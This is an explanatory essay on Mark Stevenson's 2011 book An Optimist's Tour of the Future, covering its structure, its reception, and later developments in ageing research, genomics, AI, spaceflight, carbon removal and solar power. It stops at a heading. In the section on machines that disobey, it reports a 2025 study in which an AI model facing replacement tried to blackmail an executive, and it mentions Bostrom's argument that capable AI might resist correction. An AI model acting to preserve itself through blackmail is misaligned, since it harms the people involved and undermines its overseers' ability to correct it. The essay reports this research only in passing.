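# Mark Stevenson's An Optimist's Tour of the Future (2011): aims, structure and reception

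## What did Stevenson set out to do, and how is the book built?

*An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011) is a popular science travelogue by Mark Stevenson, a British writer and comedian born in 1971. He travels the world asking scientists, inventors and futurists what comes next for humanity. His subjects include ageing, genetics, robots, spaceflight, solar power, farming and climate change. Profile Books published the book in Britain on 6 January 2011, and Avery, a Penguin imprint, published it in the United States on 3 February, according to OverDrive's ebook listing. A British paperback came out in July 2012, and by late 2015 the book was available in nine other languages.

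Stevenson had read a newspaper report suggesting that he stood a very good chance of living to a hundred, and he wanted to know what sort of world he would live in, according to The Earthbound Report's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future, by Mark Stevenson* (2011). The Marginalian's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* (2011) describes his motive more darkly, as a confrontation with his own mortality. The two motives are slightly different, but both lead to the question in the book's subtitle, "what's next?"

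In Forces of Geek's *A Conversation with Mark Stevenson*, he gave a less tidy account of the book's origins. He said it grew out of a career he hated, running a marketing agency for technology firms, and out of his worries that the public wasn't engaging with important new knowledge and that the story people tell about the future had become relentlessly gloomy. Metcalf reports in *Conversations at Scarfes Bar* that a neighbour who was a literary agent also helped bring the book about.

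By Stevenson's own count, which Lewis (2011) quotes in *The optimism of Mark Stevenson*, his trip covered more than 60,000 miles and four continents, and included meetings with over thirty "geniuses" and four robots, as well as two terrible conversations with computers.

### How much of a layman is he?

In a podcast written up by the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, Stevenson described the book as a travelogue about science for non-scientists. He modelled it on the travel writers Bill Bryson and Michael Palin as much as on any science writer. The introduction to the Forces of Geek interview presents him as an everyman who asks the questions the reader would ask.

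Stevenson has more technical training than most people. He took a first-class degree in information technology at the University of Salford, worked for Ovum, an IT industry think tank, and then freelanced as a cryptography consultant. In 2011 the Austrian festival Elevate billed him as an expert in computer-aided systems engineering and prime number cryptography (codes that rely on how hard it is to split a huge number into its prime factors). It also credited him with several "very heavy, expensive books" on the two subjects. In those years, Metcalf writes, he might talk to heads of security at the European Central Bank in Frankfurt and then fly off to play a gig with his band.

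Some reviewers overstated Stevenson's scientific credentials. Chemistry World called him a "humorous scientist", Morris, in *An Optimist's Tour of the Future by Mark Stevenson*, called him a "stand up comic slash scientist", and Public Radio Tulsa's *An Optimist's Tour of the Future* introduced him as a "science expert". None of his biographies mentions him doing research in any natural science.

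So the pose is mostly credible. A cryptography consultant is about as lost in a genetics laboratory, or on a farm in the Australian Outback, as anybody else. Stevenson told The Bookbag (2011) that a scientist is only a scientist in one area, and often knows less than other people about the rest. The pose is least credible in the chapters on computers and the internet, and in the closing argument, which takes a pattern of growth that anyone trained in computing would know well and extends it to biology and nanotechnology.

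Stevenson's career gave him practice in explaining specialist ideas to general audiences. He told Forces of Geek about a man at Microsoft who admitted that he didn't understand his own presentation and thought he'd lose his job if he made it understandable. Stevenson resolved to do the opposite. He took up stand-up comedy, partly to learn how to reach anyone (at his first gig he told jokes about Einstein to thirty hard-drinking East Londoners), and set up two companies concerned with learning and science communication. The weakness of his method is that an outsider has few ways to tell whether a confident claim is sound, and mostly has to rely on the person making it.

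### Four parts, sixteen chapters

Stevenson started his tour at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. His own definition, in the Forces of Geek interview, goes further and includes living for thousands of years. He chose the subject because the debate around it struck him as "a car-crash of science, technology, ethics and social policy". He wanted to disorientate himself so that he would have to untangle everything afterwards.

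The American edition has sixteen chapters in four parts, which the catalogue of the Wellcome Collection, a London museum and library, lists as Man, Machine, Mother Earth and Me. Most of the chapter titles are jokes or read like scraps of conversation, and they barely indicate the chapters' subjects. The best guide is Bryan Walker's review for CleanTechies, *An Optimist's Tour of the Future*, which goes through the subjects in order. Walker explicitly links only one title to its subject, so the other matches below are inferences.

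| Part | Chapter title | Subject | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | "The world's most dangerous idea" | Transhumanism and longer lives | Inferred from the phrase and the order |
| Man | "The most wondrous map" | The human genome | Inferred from the title and the order |
| Man | "My lab should not be trusted" | Biotechnology and its dangers | Inferred from the order |
| Machine | "Can you turn all the buttons on?" | Robots | Inferred from the order |
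| Machine | "Like explaining Shakespeare to a dog" | Artificial intelligence | Inferred from the order |
| Machine | "Invisibly small and magical" | Nanotechnology | Stated by Walker |
| Machine | "The biggest, baddest kid on the block" | Commercial spaceflight | Inferred from the order |
| Machine | "A constant and complete intercourse" | The internet | Inferred from the order |
| Mother Earth | "World leaders still don't really get it" | Climate science and carbon removal | Inferred from the order |
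| Mother Earth | "I'm a disruptive guy. I like disruption" | Energy and printed solar cells | Inferred from the order |
| Mother Earth | "The black phantom" | Biochar and algae fuel in New Zealand | Inferred from the order |
| Mother Earth | "A little bit of a big amount" | Australian farms and soil carbon | Inferred from the order |
| Mother Earth | "The best job in the world" | The Maldives and its president | Inferred from the order |
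| Me | "Making a road where there isn't one" | Conclusions | Inferred for the part as a whole |
| Me | "Future shock" | Conclusions | Inferred for the part as a whole |
| Me | "Hello, and thanks for all the fish" | Conclusions | Inferred for the part as a whole |

The first match is among the more certain ones. People have long applied that phrase to transhumanism, and Sorgner bases a chapter on it in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*. The matches in Mother Earth rely on Walker describing five stops and the catalogue listing five titles. If one of those stops continued into the next chapter, a row or two would be wrong.

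The British edition seems to have been slightly different. Chemistry World's review of the Profile paperback names the parts as man, machine, Earth and re-boot, and Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Book review* lists the same four. Most likely Avery, or Stevenson himself, renamed two of the parts for the United States. The British listings also give 256 pages and the American 373, though page size and type could account for that.

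In a typical chapter, Stevenson goes somewhere, meets someone, gets that person to explain their work, and then says what bothers him about it. Lewis thinks Stevenson makes the subjects approachable by concentrating on the stories of individual people, who are often quite eccentric. Morris found the short biographies as intriguing as the science, and thought the chapters could also be read one at a time, as semi-independent essays. Stevenson jokes throughout and keeps the explanations concrete. On solar power, for instance, he visits a factory where a machine prints cells onto a roll of plastic, and the reader learns why these cells give less power than silicon ones and why somebody might want them anyway.

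Stevenson does express doubts, though reviewers disagreed about how far they go. Chemistry World wrote that he never meets an idea with scepticism, and meant it as praise. Walker, in the CleanTechies review, liked the style from the start but didn't want to read about people living for thousands of years, and was reassured when Stevenson shared his misgivings. The passage Stevenson quoted to The Bookbag supports Walker. In it, Stevenson finds the idea of a rejuvenated body "very attractive" but worries that what suits him might not suit humankind. Both reviewers may have a point, since Stevenson seems readier to doubt whether a technology would be good for people than whether its inventor can make it work.

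### What he means by optimism

According to The Earthbound Report, an interviewee asks Stevenson whether he is an optimist of the "panglossian variety", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best, and he says no. His own claim is more modest and much easier to defend. He told The Bookbag, "I'm not saying the future will be better, I'm saying it could be." In a radio interview, Marketplace's *Looking at the future optimistically* (2011), he described the job as putting some good options back on the table.

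Stevenson wrote a book to make this modest claim because he thinks fatalism can bring about what it predicts. If everybody treats the future as damage limitation, nobody works for anything better, and the gloomy forecast becomes a "fait accompli", as he told Forces of Geek. He is just as critical of wishful thinkers, who he says mix denial with hope and end up apathetic, since a person who is sure that things will turn out well has no reason to do anything. In 2011 he preferred cynics to wishful thinkers because cynics at least present a challenge and can serve as "critical friends". He later described cynicism as an excuse for laziness in a list of principles for optimists, which he wrote for the Wall Street Journal and which Kanigan (2012) reposted in *You are what you do. Get on with it*.

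It's easy to run several claims together here, and they need different evidence.

Stevenson argues that a better future is possible because people are already doing everything the book describes. A working prototype is strong evidence that a thing can exist. A physical limit would count against his claim, as would a need for more energy or material than anyone can supply, or a process that works in the lab but fails every time someone tries to scale it up. One company's bankruptcy would count for much less, since somebody else can pick up the idea.

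The claim that a better future is *likely* is separate. Stevenson says he isn't making it, but he occasionally does. Talking to Forces of Geek about making gasoline from carbon dioxide in the air, he gave the fuel a couple of "technology generations" to become cheaper than fossil fuels, and added, "but that will come". He expected "a biotech Three Mile Island and a nanotech 9/11", but thought it very likely that the new tools would save many more people than they killed. Evidence about prices, dates and death tolls can count against these forecasts, and so can politics. The Earthbound Report pointed to the disputes over stem cells in the United States and genetically modified food in Britain as cases where culture and politics constrain a technology. A tour of laboratories is good evidence for the first claim but rather poor evidence that a better future is likely, because the person who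 built a machine is not especially well placed to know whether anyone will pay for it.

Stevenson also makes a claim about hope, that people who can't imagine a better future can't make one. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it in these interviews. Testing it would require showing that hopeful people do more, not just that they feel better. His own remarks about wishful thinkers count against any simple version of the claim, because their hope stops them from acting. The claim has to be limited to hope that leaves the outcome open.

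Stevenson would presumably accept being held to this, since in a later essay, *Successful optimist principle 6*, he asks optimists to commit to evidence whatever their beliefs, and to behave more like engineers than politicians. He has also moved away from the word "optimist", telling Metcalf that he considers himself "possibilistic" rather than optimistic.

### The argument of the closing chapters

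Kelly (2011) writes in *Book Review of An Optimist's Tour of the Future* that the tour ends with Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist. Walker writes in CleanTechies that Stevenson came away from the whole tour resolved to "embrace the exponential".

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each period, while linear growth adds a constant amount. Something that doubles every two years is 32 times as large after ten years and 1,024 times as large after twenty, so people who expect the next decade to resemble the last will be badly wrong about it. The Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil* summarises a talk in which Kurzweil applied this idea to progress as a whole. He said that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and that the next ninety years will therefore bring as much change as the last 10,000. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches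 by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 512), or 10,220 years of progress at today's pace. But under the same rule the whole of the past adds up to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or about twenty years at that pace, so the last 10,000 years are the wrong comparison. The result also depends entirely on the doubling continuing for another nine decades.

Stevenson's use of the idea, as Walker reports it, is more careful. He sees information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology all accelerating so fast that it becomes almost impossible to foresee where they will lead. That's a good reason to stop planning as if change were linear, but it doesn't imply that the result will be pleasant, since a future nobody can foresee might as easily be a bad one. Walker remarked that climate change may grow exponentially too.

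The other lessons concern who will do the work. The Marginalian describes the book's advice as "mental reboots" away from linear thinking and the habit of seeing innovation as handed down from the top. Stevenson told Marketplace that government has hardly changed in 300 years, while medicine and technology change all the time, and that the gap between legislation and technology can be dangerous. He wanted to redesign institutions to deal with information faster. He told The Bookbag that the book discusses the need for institutional innovation, and that he had lost faith in the present structure of government. His next project, The Age of Smart, was to let people use mobile phones to set each other to work on problems such as climate change.

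He told Forces of Geek even more bluntly that the answers on energy and the environment would come "not from governments but from the network", by which he seems to mean loosely connected people and firms who share what they make. This is hard to reconcile with the call for reform. Redesigning governments isn't urgent if they hardly matter. But if the gap between law and technology is as dangerous as he says, somebody has to change the law, and a network of volunteers has no power to do that.

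## What does the book say about longer lives, genes and intelligent machines, and what has happened since?

### Life extension

The book opens with people who hope to defeat old age. Stevenson's interviewees included Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as Cory Doctorow notes in his Boing Boing review. The opening chapter's title, "The world's most dangerous idea", echoes a debate Bostrom joined. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would most threaten humanity's welfare, and the political economist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) reduced Fukuyama's case to three assumptions, namely that humans share a unique essence, that only those who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it.

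Bostrom argued against all three. He said that a conscious, moral visitor from space would deserve respect without any human essence, and that if "essence" just means the capacity for moral agency, a longer life or a better memory doesn't take it away. He agreed that enhancement could lead to discrimination, and wanted enhancements to be as cheap and widely available as possible, but he generally let individuals decide whether to use them.

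Stevenson's worry that what suits him might not suit humankind applies to that choice, because someone deciding only for himself has little reason to consider the harm to others if everyone decides the same way. He told The Bookbag that he would still like to see the next 300 years, partly to learn some maths and find out why people like cricket. He thought overpopulation might be less of a problem than people feared, because he expected the world's population to peak at around 9 billion and then decline. In 2024, the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. But such forecasts assume that people will keep dying at roughly the usual ages, so they can't show that there would be room for everyone if people lived much longer.

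Aubrey de Grey, an advocate of life extension (medical research that aims to slow or repair ageing so that people live much longer in good health), told Stevenson that people could live to 1,000. Lewis attributes this claim to de Grey's work on rodents, but de Grey, who trained in computer science, is mainly a theorist. He sees ageing as damage that builds up in cells and tissues, and thinks medicine could keep repairing it. The figure of 1,000 comes from a young adult's risk of dying, which in a rich country is very roughly 1 in 1,000 per year. If repairs could hold the risk there forever, people would live another 1,000 years on average, and about 37% would live at least that long.

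The arithmetic is correct, but the risk of death in adults doubles about every eight years, so a risk of 1 in 1,000 at 35 becomes about 1 in 4 at 99. De Grey's claim depends on a treatment that stops this doubling, and nobody had one by late 2026. No one is verified to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived countries. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing itself. Their findings also count against the newspaper report that prompted Stevenson's tour.

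The research has become more serious, though. De Grey's current foundation has been combining several treatments in middle-aged mice, hoping to extend their lives by at least a year. In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences announced that it had permission to test in people a method of resetting cells to a younger state, starting with damaged optic nerves. Neither project is close to making people live for 1,000 years. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

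### Genes

Stevenson discussed DNA with George Church, a Harvard geneticist. Church was one of several scientists who helped start the Human Genome Project, though Forces of Geek credited him with launching it. Stevenson also had his own genome profiled, according to Profile Books. Consumer profiles then usually covered up to a million selected points out of about three billion letters, because reading all of them was still expensive.

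The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a whole genome at about $21,000 in January 2011, the month the book came out in Britain. By May 2022 its figure was about $500. In 2025 the manufacturer Ultima Genomics was advertising an $80 genome, though advertised prices leave out some of the costs the institute counts.

Of everything in the book, this gives about the best support to Stevenson's case for thinking exponentially. The fortyfold fall in cost between 2011 and 2022 is close to what halving every two years would produce. But the cost had dropped more than three hundredfold in the three years or so before the book appeared, as new machines replaced the old method, and anyone who extended that trend would have expected genomes to be practically free by 2015.

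Medicine changed more slowly than the price did. The biggest advance used CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. Stevenson couldn't have described this tool, because researchers only showed in 2012 that they could program it to cut DNA at a chosen place. Britain approved the first treatment based on it in November 2023, for two inherited blood disorders. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a gene-editing drug they had designed for his particular mutation.

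Synthetic biology goes beyond reading or correcting genes to designing and building new genetic instructions for living cells. Natalie Jubb, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in 2017, was struck by Stevenson's account of research groups with engineered bacteria that consume carbon dioxide and excrete diesel or ethanol. Such bacteria existed, but Joule Unlimited, a Massachusetts company that pursued the idea with Church among its advisers, ran out of money and closed in 2017.

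Other parts of the field did better. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Stevenson would probably recognise this pairing of AI and genetics, since he told The Bookbag that the "combination and interplay" of inventions had impressed him more than any single one.

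### Sociable robots and an automated scientist

In Boston, Stevenson met what Profile Books calls "a robot with mood swings". According to The Earthbound Report, he talked to Cynthia Breazeal, an engineer who builds sociable robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The chapter title, "Can you turn all the buttons on?", suggests that the robot was Leonardo, a furry creature with large ears. Breazeal's group taught Leonardo by pointing at buttons, naming them and showing it how to switch them on. They then tested whether it had learned the general goal or had only memorised which buttons to press.

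Breazeal's earlier robot Kismet, a mechanical head with big eyes and red lips, shows how such moods can work. It had three numerical "drives", for company, stimulation and rest. If people ignored Kismet, the number for company drifted out of its normal range and the face turned sad. If someone waved a toy too close for too long, the robot looked annoyed or pulled away. People then adjusted their behaviour, as they would with a baby, and this brought the numbers back into range. This works as long as people react to the robot's face, whether or not the robot feels anything.

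Breazeal tried to bring the idea into people's homes with Jibo, a tabletop robot that swivelled and made conversation. A crowdfunding campaign raised more than $3 million for it in 2014, and it went on sale in 2017 for $899. It was effectively finished by 2019, when its owners said they would switch off the servers it depended on. Smart speakers from Amazon and Google did most of the same jobs for far less. Huge numbers of people did later talk to machines, but these were chatbots without faces.

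The next chapter, "Like explaining Shakespeare to a dog", is almost certainly about Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell. Stevenson told Forces of Geek that he visited Cornell on his tour, and Jubb describes an AI in the book that derives scientific laws from raw data. Lipson and his student Michael Schmidt had built a program that does this, called Eureqa.

They tested it on a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which swings so chaotically that nobody can predict it for long. They gave the software the angles and speeds of the two arms, and within about a day it produced an equation for the system's total energy, according to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Rise of the Machines*. In Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010), the presenters say instead that the computer rediscovered F = ma, Newton's second law of motion. The energy equation is more plausible, because Lipson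 had asked the program to find something that stays the same while the pendulum moves.

Eureqa uses symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas. It starts with random formulas, keeps those that fit the data best without being too long, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* compares it to a much more powerful version of Excel's curve-fitting. Lipson stressed that the program had no physics built into it. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in a published comment, arguing that it could find the energy equation only because people had put some mechanics into the rule that scores the formulas.

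Then Gurol Suel, a biologist in Texas, sent Lipson measurements from inside a bacterium. Eureqa returned two equations that fitted the data and predicted new data, but neither man knew what the equations meant, so they felt unable to publish them. Lipson told Cornell Alumni Magazine that they had struggled to explain them for three years, though he thought he might finally have the answer.

Jubb remembers the book's AI as one that had learned to explain its results to its creators. In August 2010, a few months before publication, Lipson told Radiolab that this was still a challenge to come, so either Stevenson reported a very early attempt or Jubb remembers a goal as something already achieved. The chapter title, in which the dog stands for us, fits the goal better, since a machine may one day find something it can't explain to us.

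Lipson moved to Columbia University in 2015. According to Columbia Engineering, he studies whether robots can design other robots or become self-aware. Schmidt's company sold Eureqa to a larger software firm in 2017. Newer programs still do symbolic regression, but most of the AI that has changed science since then uses neural networks, which don't usually produce a short equation.

### Will people remain the most intelligent machines?

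Bryan Walker writes in his CleanTechies review that Stevenson gives reasons why "we're likely to remain the most intelligent machines on the planet", but he doesn't say what they are. One may have been curiosity, which Stevenson described to Forces of Geek as the century's most important skill, using an interviewee's phrase, "The Questing Disposition". This is a guess, because he was talking about education there.

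On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude, the company's AI, had found it with him (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). If Stevenson meant that no machine would outdo people at the hardest intellectual work, the result showed him wrong within sixteen years of the book's publication.

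The proof also bears on the problem that Lipson and Suel ran into. It was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but no person could read 17 million lines and feel they understood them. Steven Strogatz, a Cornell mathematician, had worried on Radiolab that scientists would become bystanders "listening to the oracle", while Suel expected simple principles to turn up underneath. The first version of the proof fits Strogatz's fear. Five days later came a version of 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) also confirmed, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It is more than 200 times shorter, which so far gives some support to Suel's view, though it is still very long for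 a human reader.

Epoch AI, a research group, however, found weaknesses when it tested six recent models on ordinary professional tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

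These are weaknesses of judgement, so in late 2026 one could still defend a narrower version of Stevenson's forecast, in which people are better at deciding what is worth doing and noticing when it has gone wrong. It would be rash to assume that they will remain better, though. Two Claude models had already reached a contractor's level at one of Epoch's tasks, analysing a data centre, which no program could have attempted in 2011.

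Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, is the best-known advocate of the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee life afterwards. Lewis summarises his view in the book as a belief that humans will soon merge with technology and become a new species. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

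Kurzweil's prediction about intelligent machines looks much better than it did in 2011, but his prediction that people would merge with them doesn't. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024, and it let a paralysed man move a cursor by thinking. The implant restores an ability but doesn't add intelligence. Meanwhile, AI has become more intelligent in data centres without being connected to human brains. This is awkward for Kurzweil because he expected the merger to keep people from falling behind the machines.

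### Nanotechnology, spaceflight and the internet

Stevenson presented nanotechnology as an "industrial revolution 2.0", a phrase that appears in Technology Liberation Front's *Mark Stevenson on his tour of the future* (2011). Nanotechnology covers two very different things. Eric Drexler, whom Stevenson interviewed, proposed molecular manufacturing, in which molecule-sized machines build products by placing molecules. Doctorow mentions working prototypes for filtering water and generating energy, which use very small structures but no molecular factory.

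Only the more modest kind of nanotechnology has arrived. For example, tiny fat particles carried the genetic material in the most widely used Covid-19 vaccines. Chemists have also made molecular motors, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize for such work. But nobody has built Drexler's factory. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that it was impossible because the machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler replied that his design didn't need such fingers. He has since written extensively about AI.

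To learn about commercial spaceflight, Stevenson visited the Mojave spaceport in California, where he was surprised to find right-wing, military-minded capitalists who were also "fierce environmentalists". He told The Bookbag that space would become much cheaper over the next hundred years. Launch costs had already fallen sharply by 2018, when Harry Jones of NASA compared about $54,500 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle with $2,720 on SpaceX's Falcon 9 in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*.

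Space tourism disappointed people by comparison. The Earthbound Report says Stevenson concluded he might well get his holiday in space. He also talked to a man Penguin Random House describes as "the Spaniard who's putting a hotel in space", presumably Xavier Claramunt, whose Galactic Suite was due to open in 2012 but never did. Virgin Galactic tested its spaceplanes at Mojave. It lost one in a fatal crash in 2014 and only began commercial flights in 2023, for people who could pay hundreds of thousands of dollars.

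Stevenson's guide to the internet was Vint Cerf, who co-designed the rules computers use to exchange data on it. Walker says the discussion ends on the word "entangled", in a good sense. Stevenson admitted to annoyances but thought interconnectedness good on balance, and he advised anyone who found it too much to turn it off. The internet's spread, from about a third of the world's people in 2011 to about three quarters in 2025, has justified his enthusiasm. His advice has held up less well, since in December 2025 Australia began requiring social media companies to keep out children under 16 rather than leaving children to decide when to turn it off.

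### Accidents, and machines that disobey

Stevenson's warning of "a biotech Three Mile Island and a nanotech 9/11" covers both accidents, like the one at the American nuclear power station in 1979, and deliberate attacks. A reader on Goodreads wrote in 2020 that Stevenson handles such dangers by going back over earlier technologies, each of which had a catastrophe or near miss, and showing that new laws and tighter regulation followed.

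The nanotech attack hasn't happened, and without molecular manufacturing it's hard to say what it would consist of. The biotech accident may have happened already, on a far larger scale than Three Mile Island. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's expert group on the origins of Covid-19 thought the evidence favoured a spread from animals, but couldn't rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the data the group needed. If nobody can establish the cause, it's hard to draw the lesson that such an accident was supposed to teach.

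Bostrom had raised a deeper objection to learning from catastrophes in 2002, which is that nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. He later applied this to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong goals might resist correction. It is unclear whether Stevenson discusses that danger. The reviews by Walker, Lewis and Chemistry World don't mention AI acting against its makers' intentions, but they are short, and Stevenson told Forces of Geek that he gives the downsides of nearly everything he encountered. If he did expect people to remain more intelligent than machines, the danger would have seemed remote to him.

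Stevenson told Forces of Geek that technology is "a dumb tool" and that what matters is how people use it, but he told The Bookbag, following the writer Kevin Kelly, that technology "has its own wants and needs". The first remark was about Twitter and the second about the course of invention, so neither is a view about AI. Still, later AI research makes the first harder to defend. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI models control of email at a fictional company, where they could read that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though nobody had asked it to.

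Stevenson later turned to other subjects. His London Speaker Bureau biography lists his themes as climate change, social inequality, the decay of democracy and market failure, and AI isn't among them.

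## What does the book say about energy and climate, and what has happened since?

Stevenson devotes one part of the book to climate change, which Bryan Walker's CleanTechies review called the "litmus test" of his realism. Stevenson treats it as a question of risk. He is gentle with members of the public who doubt the science, but says that an incomplete picture isn't necessarily wrong and that he would not want to bet against the scientists. He then meets people who think they can do something about climate change.

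### Direct air capture

Wally Broecker, a leading climate scientist at Columbia University, understood the effects of burning all the fossil fuels but expected the world to burn them anyway. He therefore backed his colleague Klaus Lackner, a physicist who wanted to remove carbon dioxide from the open air and lock it away in rock. Discover's *What will it take to ditch all that carbon* reports that Broecker and the writer Robert Kunzig proposed a collector the size of the Great Wall of China in their book *Fixing Climate*. McKendrick's *The Original Sky Scrubber* traces Lackner's idea to an evening in 1992 when he and a friend, over a few beers, imagined colonies of self-replicating machines that would turn the gas into mountains of stone.

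Direct air capture means removing carbon dioxide from ordinary air with machines, for storage or use. The gas made up only about one molecule in 2,500 of the air in 2011, so a machine has to bring a huge amount of air into contact with something that grabs carbon dioxide, and then make that material let go again. Letting go is usually the costly step, because most designs need heat for it. Lackner found a plastic resin that takes up the gas when dry and releases it when wet:

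CO₃²⁻ + CO₂ + H₂O ⇌ 2HCO₃⁻

In dry air, carbonate in the resin absorbs carbon dioxide and turns into bicarbonate. Wetting the resin reverses the reaction and releases the gas. Wind can replace fans and water can replace most of the heat, but someone still has to collect, compress and store the gas.

Stevenson wrote in a New Statesman article, *How fences could save the planet* (2011), that Lackner's scrubber worked "cheaply and efficiently". Lackner's team needed $20 million for a commercial prototype, and Stevenson invited readers to contribute. The low cost was a forecast, since nobody had run such a machine commercially. In June 2011 a panel of the American Physical Society put the cost of a different design at about $600 per tonne. Lackner's company ran out of money within a few years. He moved to Arizona State University, which unveiled a full-sized version of his "mechanical tree" in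 2022.

The New Yorker's *Can Carbon-Dioxide Removal Save the World?* (2017) reports that most of the firms trying to capture carbon from air owed their origins to his ideas. One was Climeworks, a Swiss firm whose Mammoth plant in Iceland opened in 2024. The largest plant now running can remove 36,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to Hiar's *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026* (2026). The oil company Occidental is building a larger one, Stratos, in Texas. It is designed to remove up to 500,000 tonnes a year and is due to open at the end of 2026, about two years later than planned.

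Actual removals are far below those capacities. In *Current levels of CDR*, Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026) could find only about 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide that air capture plants had removed and stored worldwide in 2025, in data up to October. Fossil fuel use emits roughly that much in a little over a second. Things may be improving. Jendrischik (2026) reports in *Climeworks Mammoth* that two of Mammoth's collector containers were running as planned by September 2026 and that costs had halved.

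Carbon dioxide can't yet be removed "cheaply" either. *Costs and potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of $400 to $2,500 per tonne. It cites a projection of $100 to $600 once the industry removes around a billion tonnes a year, which is a long way off. The cost per tonne is higher after subtracting the emissions from building and running a plant. In published assessments, the net removal is between 23% and 90% of the captured amount.

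Carbon capture projects face shortages of both money and electricity. *Demonstration and upscaling* (Nemet, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that one American developer paused a big project in Wyoming, blaming competition for clean power from data centres and cryptocurrency firms. It also finds that an American programme for air capture and a Swedish one for bioenergy with carbon capture make up 70% of the world's public funding for demonstration projects. The American money is now in doubt. The importance of public funding is awkward for Stevenson's view that answers would come from networks rather than governments.

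Broecker argues that people are certain to burn fossil fuels, which makes a machine that removes the carbon afterwards the obvious protection. But The New Yorker called carbon removal either "the ultimate insurance policy or the ultimate moral hazard", because people who expect a rescue may take fewer precautions. This risk should have bothered Stevenson in particular, since he believes that fatalism helps to bring about what it predicts, and Broecker's forecast is fatalistic. Broecker himself grew more worried, and a week before he died in February 2019 he urged scientists to study more extreme measures, such as shading the planet.

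### Printed solar cells

Stevenson's chapter on energy begins with waste and the economic case for using less energy before generating more. He then visits Konarka, a Massachusetts company that made cheap, flexible solar cells by printing conducting plastics onto a roll of film. The factory had belonged to Polaroid, as The Earthbound Report notes, and its machines were good at coating film.

In a silicon cell, light knocks an electron loose, and the electron can travel a long way through the orderly crystal to a metal contact. In plastic, the electron stays bound to the gap it left behind, and the pair can drift only about ten millionths of a millimetre before the electron falls back. Konarka's ink therefore mixed a material that gives up electrons with one that accepts them, so that a boundary where the pair could split was always close by. The cells were weaker than silicon ones because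 many of the freed charges never got out through the jumbled mixture. They were cheaper because printing them required neither pure crystals nor furnaces, and they also worked in dim light.

Full sunshine delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre. A typical silicon panel in 2011 turned about 15% of that into electricity, or 150 watts. Printed plastic film converted roughly 4% outside the laboratory, or 40 watts. A customer therefore needed nearly four times the area for the same power, with more land or roof, mounting and labour. The film also wore out sooner, so its electricity could cost more even if the film was much cheaper per square metre.

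Stevenson told Forces of Geek that the savvier oil companies were investing in this kind of solar power, and the French company Total had put $45 million into Konarka. Konarka had raised more than $170 million from private investors by the time it filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2012, five weeks before the book's British paperback came out.

The price of silicon panels meanwhile fell from a little under $2 per watt at the start of 2011 to about 10 cents in 2024. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculates that electricity from new large solar plants became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2024. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar panels at the end of 2010 and more than 2,000 by the end of 2025.

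The book was right about solar power but wrong about which kind would succeed. Konarka compared its product with the silicon panels of the day, but silicon was getting exponentially cheaper, helped by German subsidies and huge Chinese factories. Anyone who followed Stevenson's advice to "embrace the exponential" when looking at silicon would have worried about Konarka. Researchers have since made organic cells, the type Konarka developed, with efficiencies of about 20% in the laboratory, but these still have to compete with very cheap silicon.

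### Charcoal and pond algae

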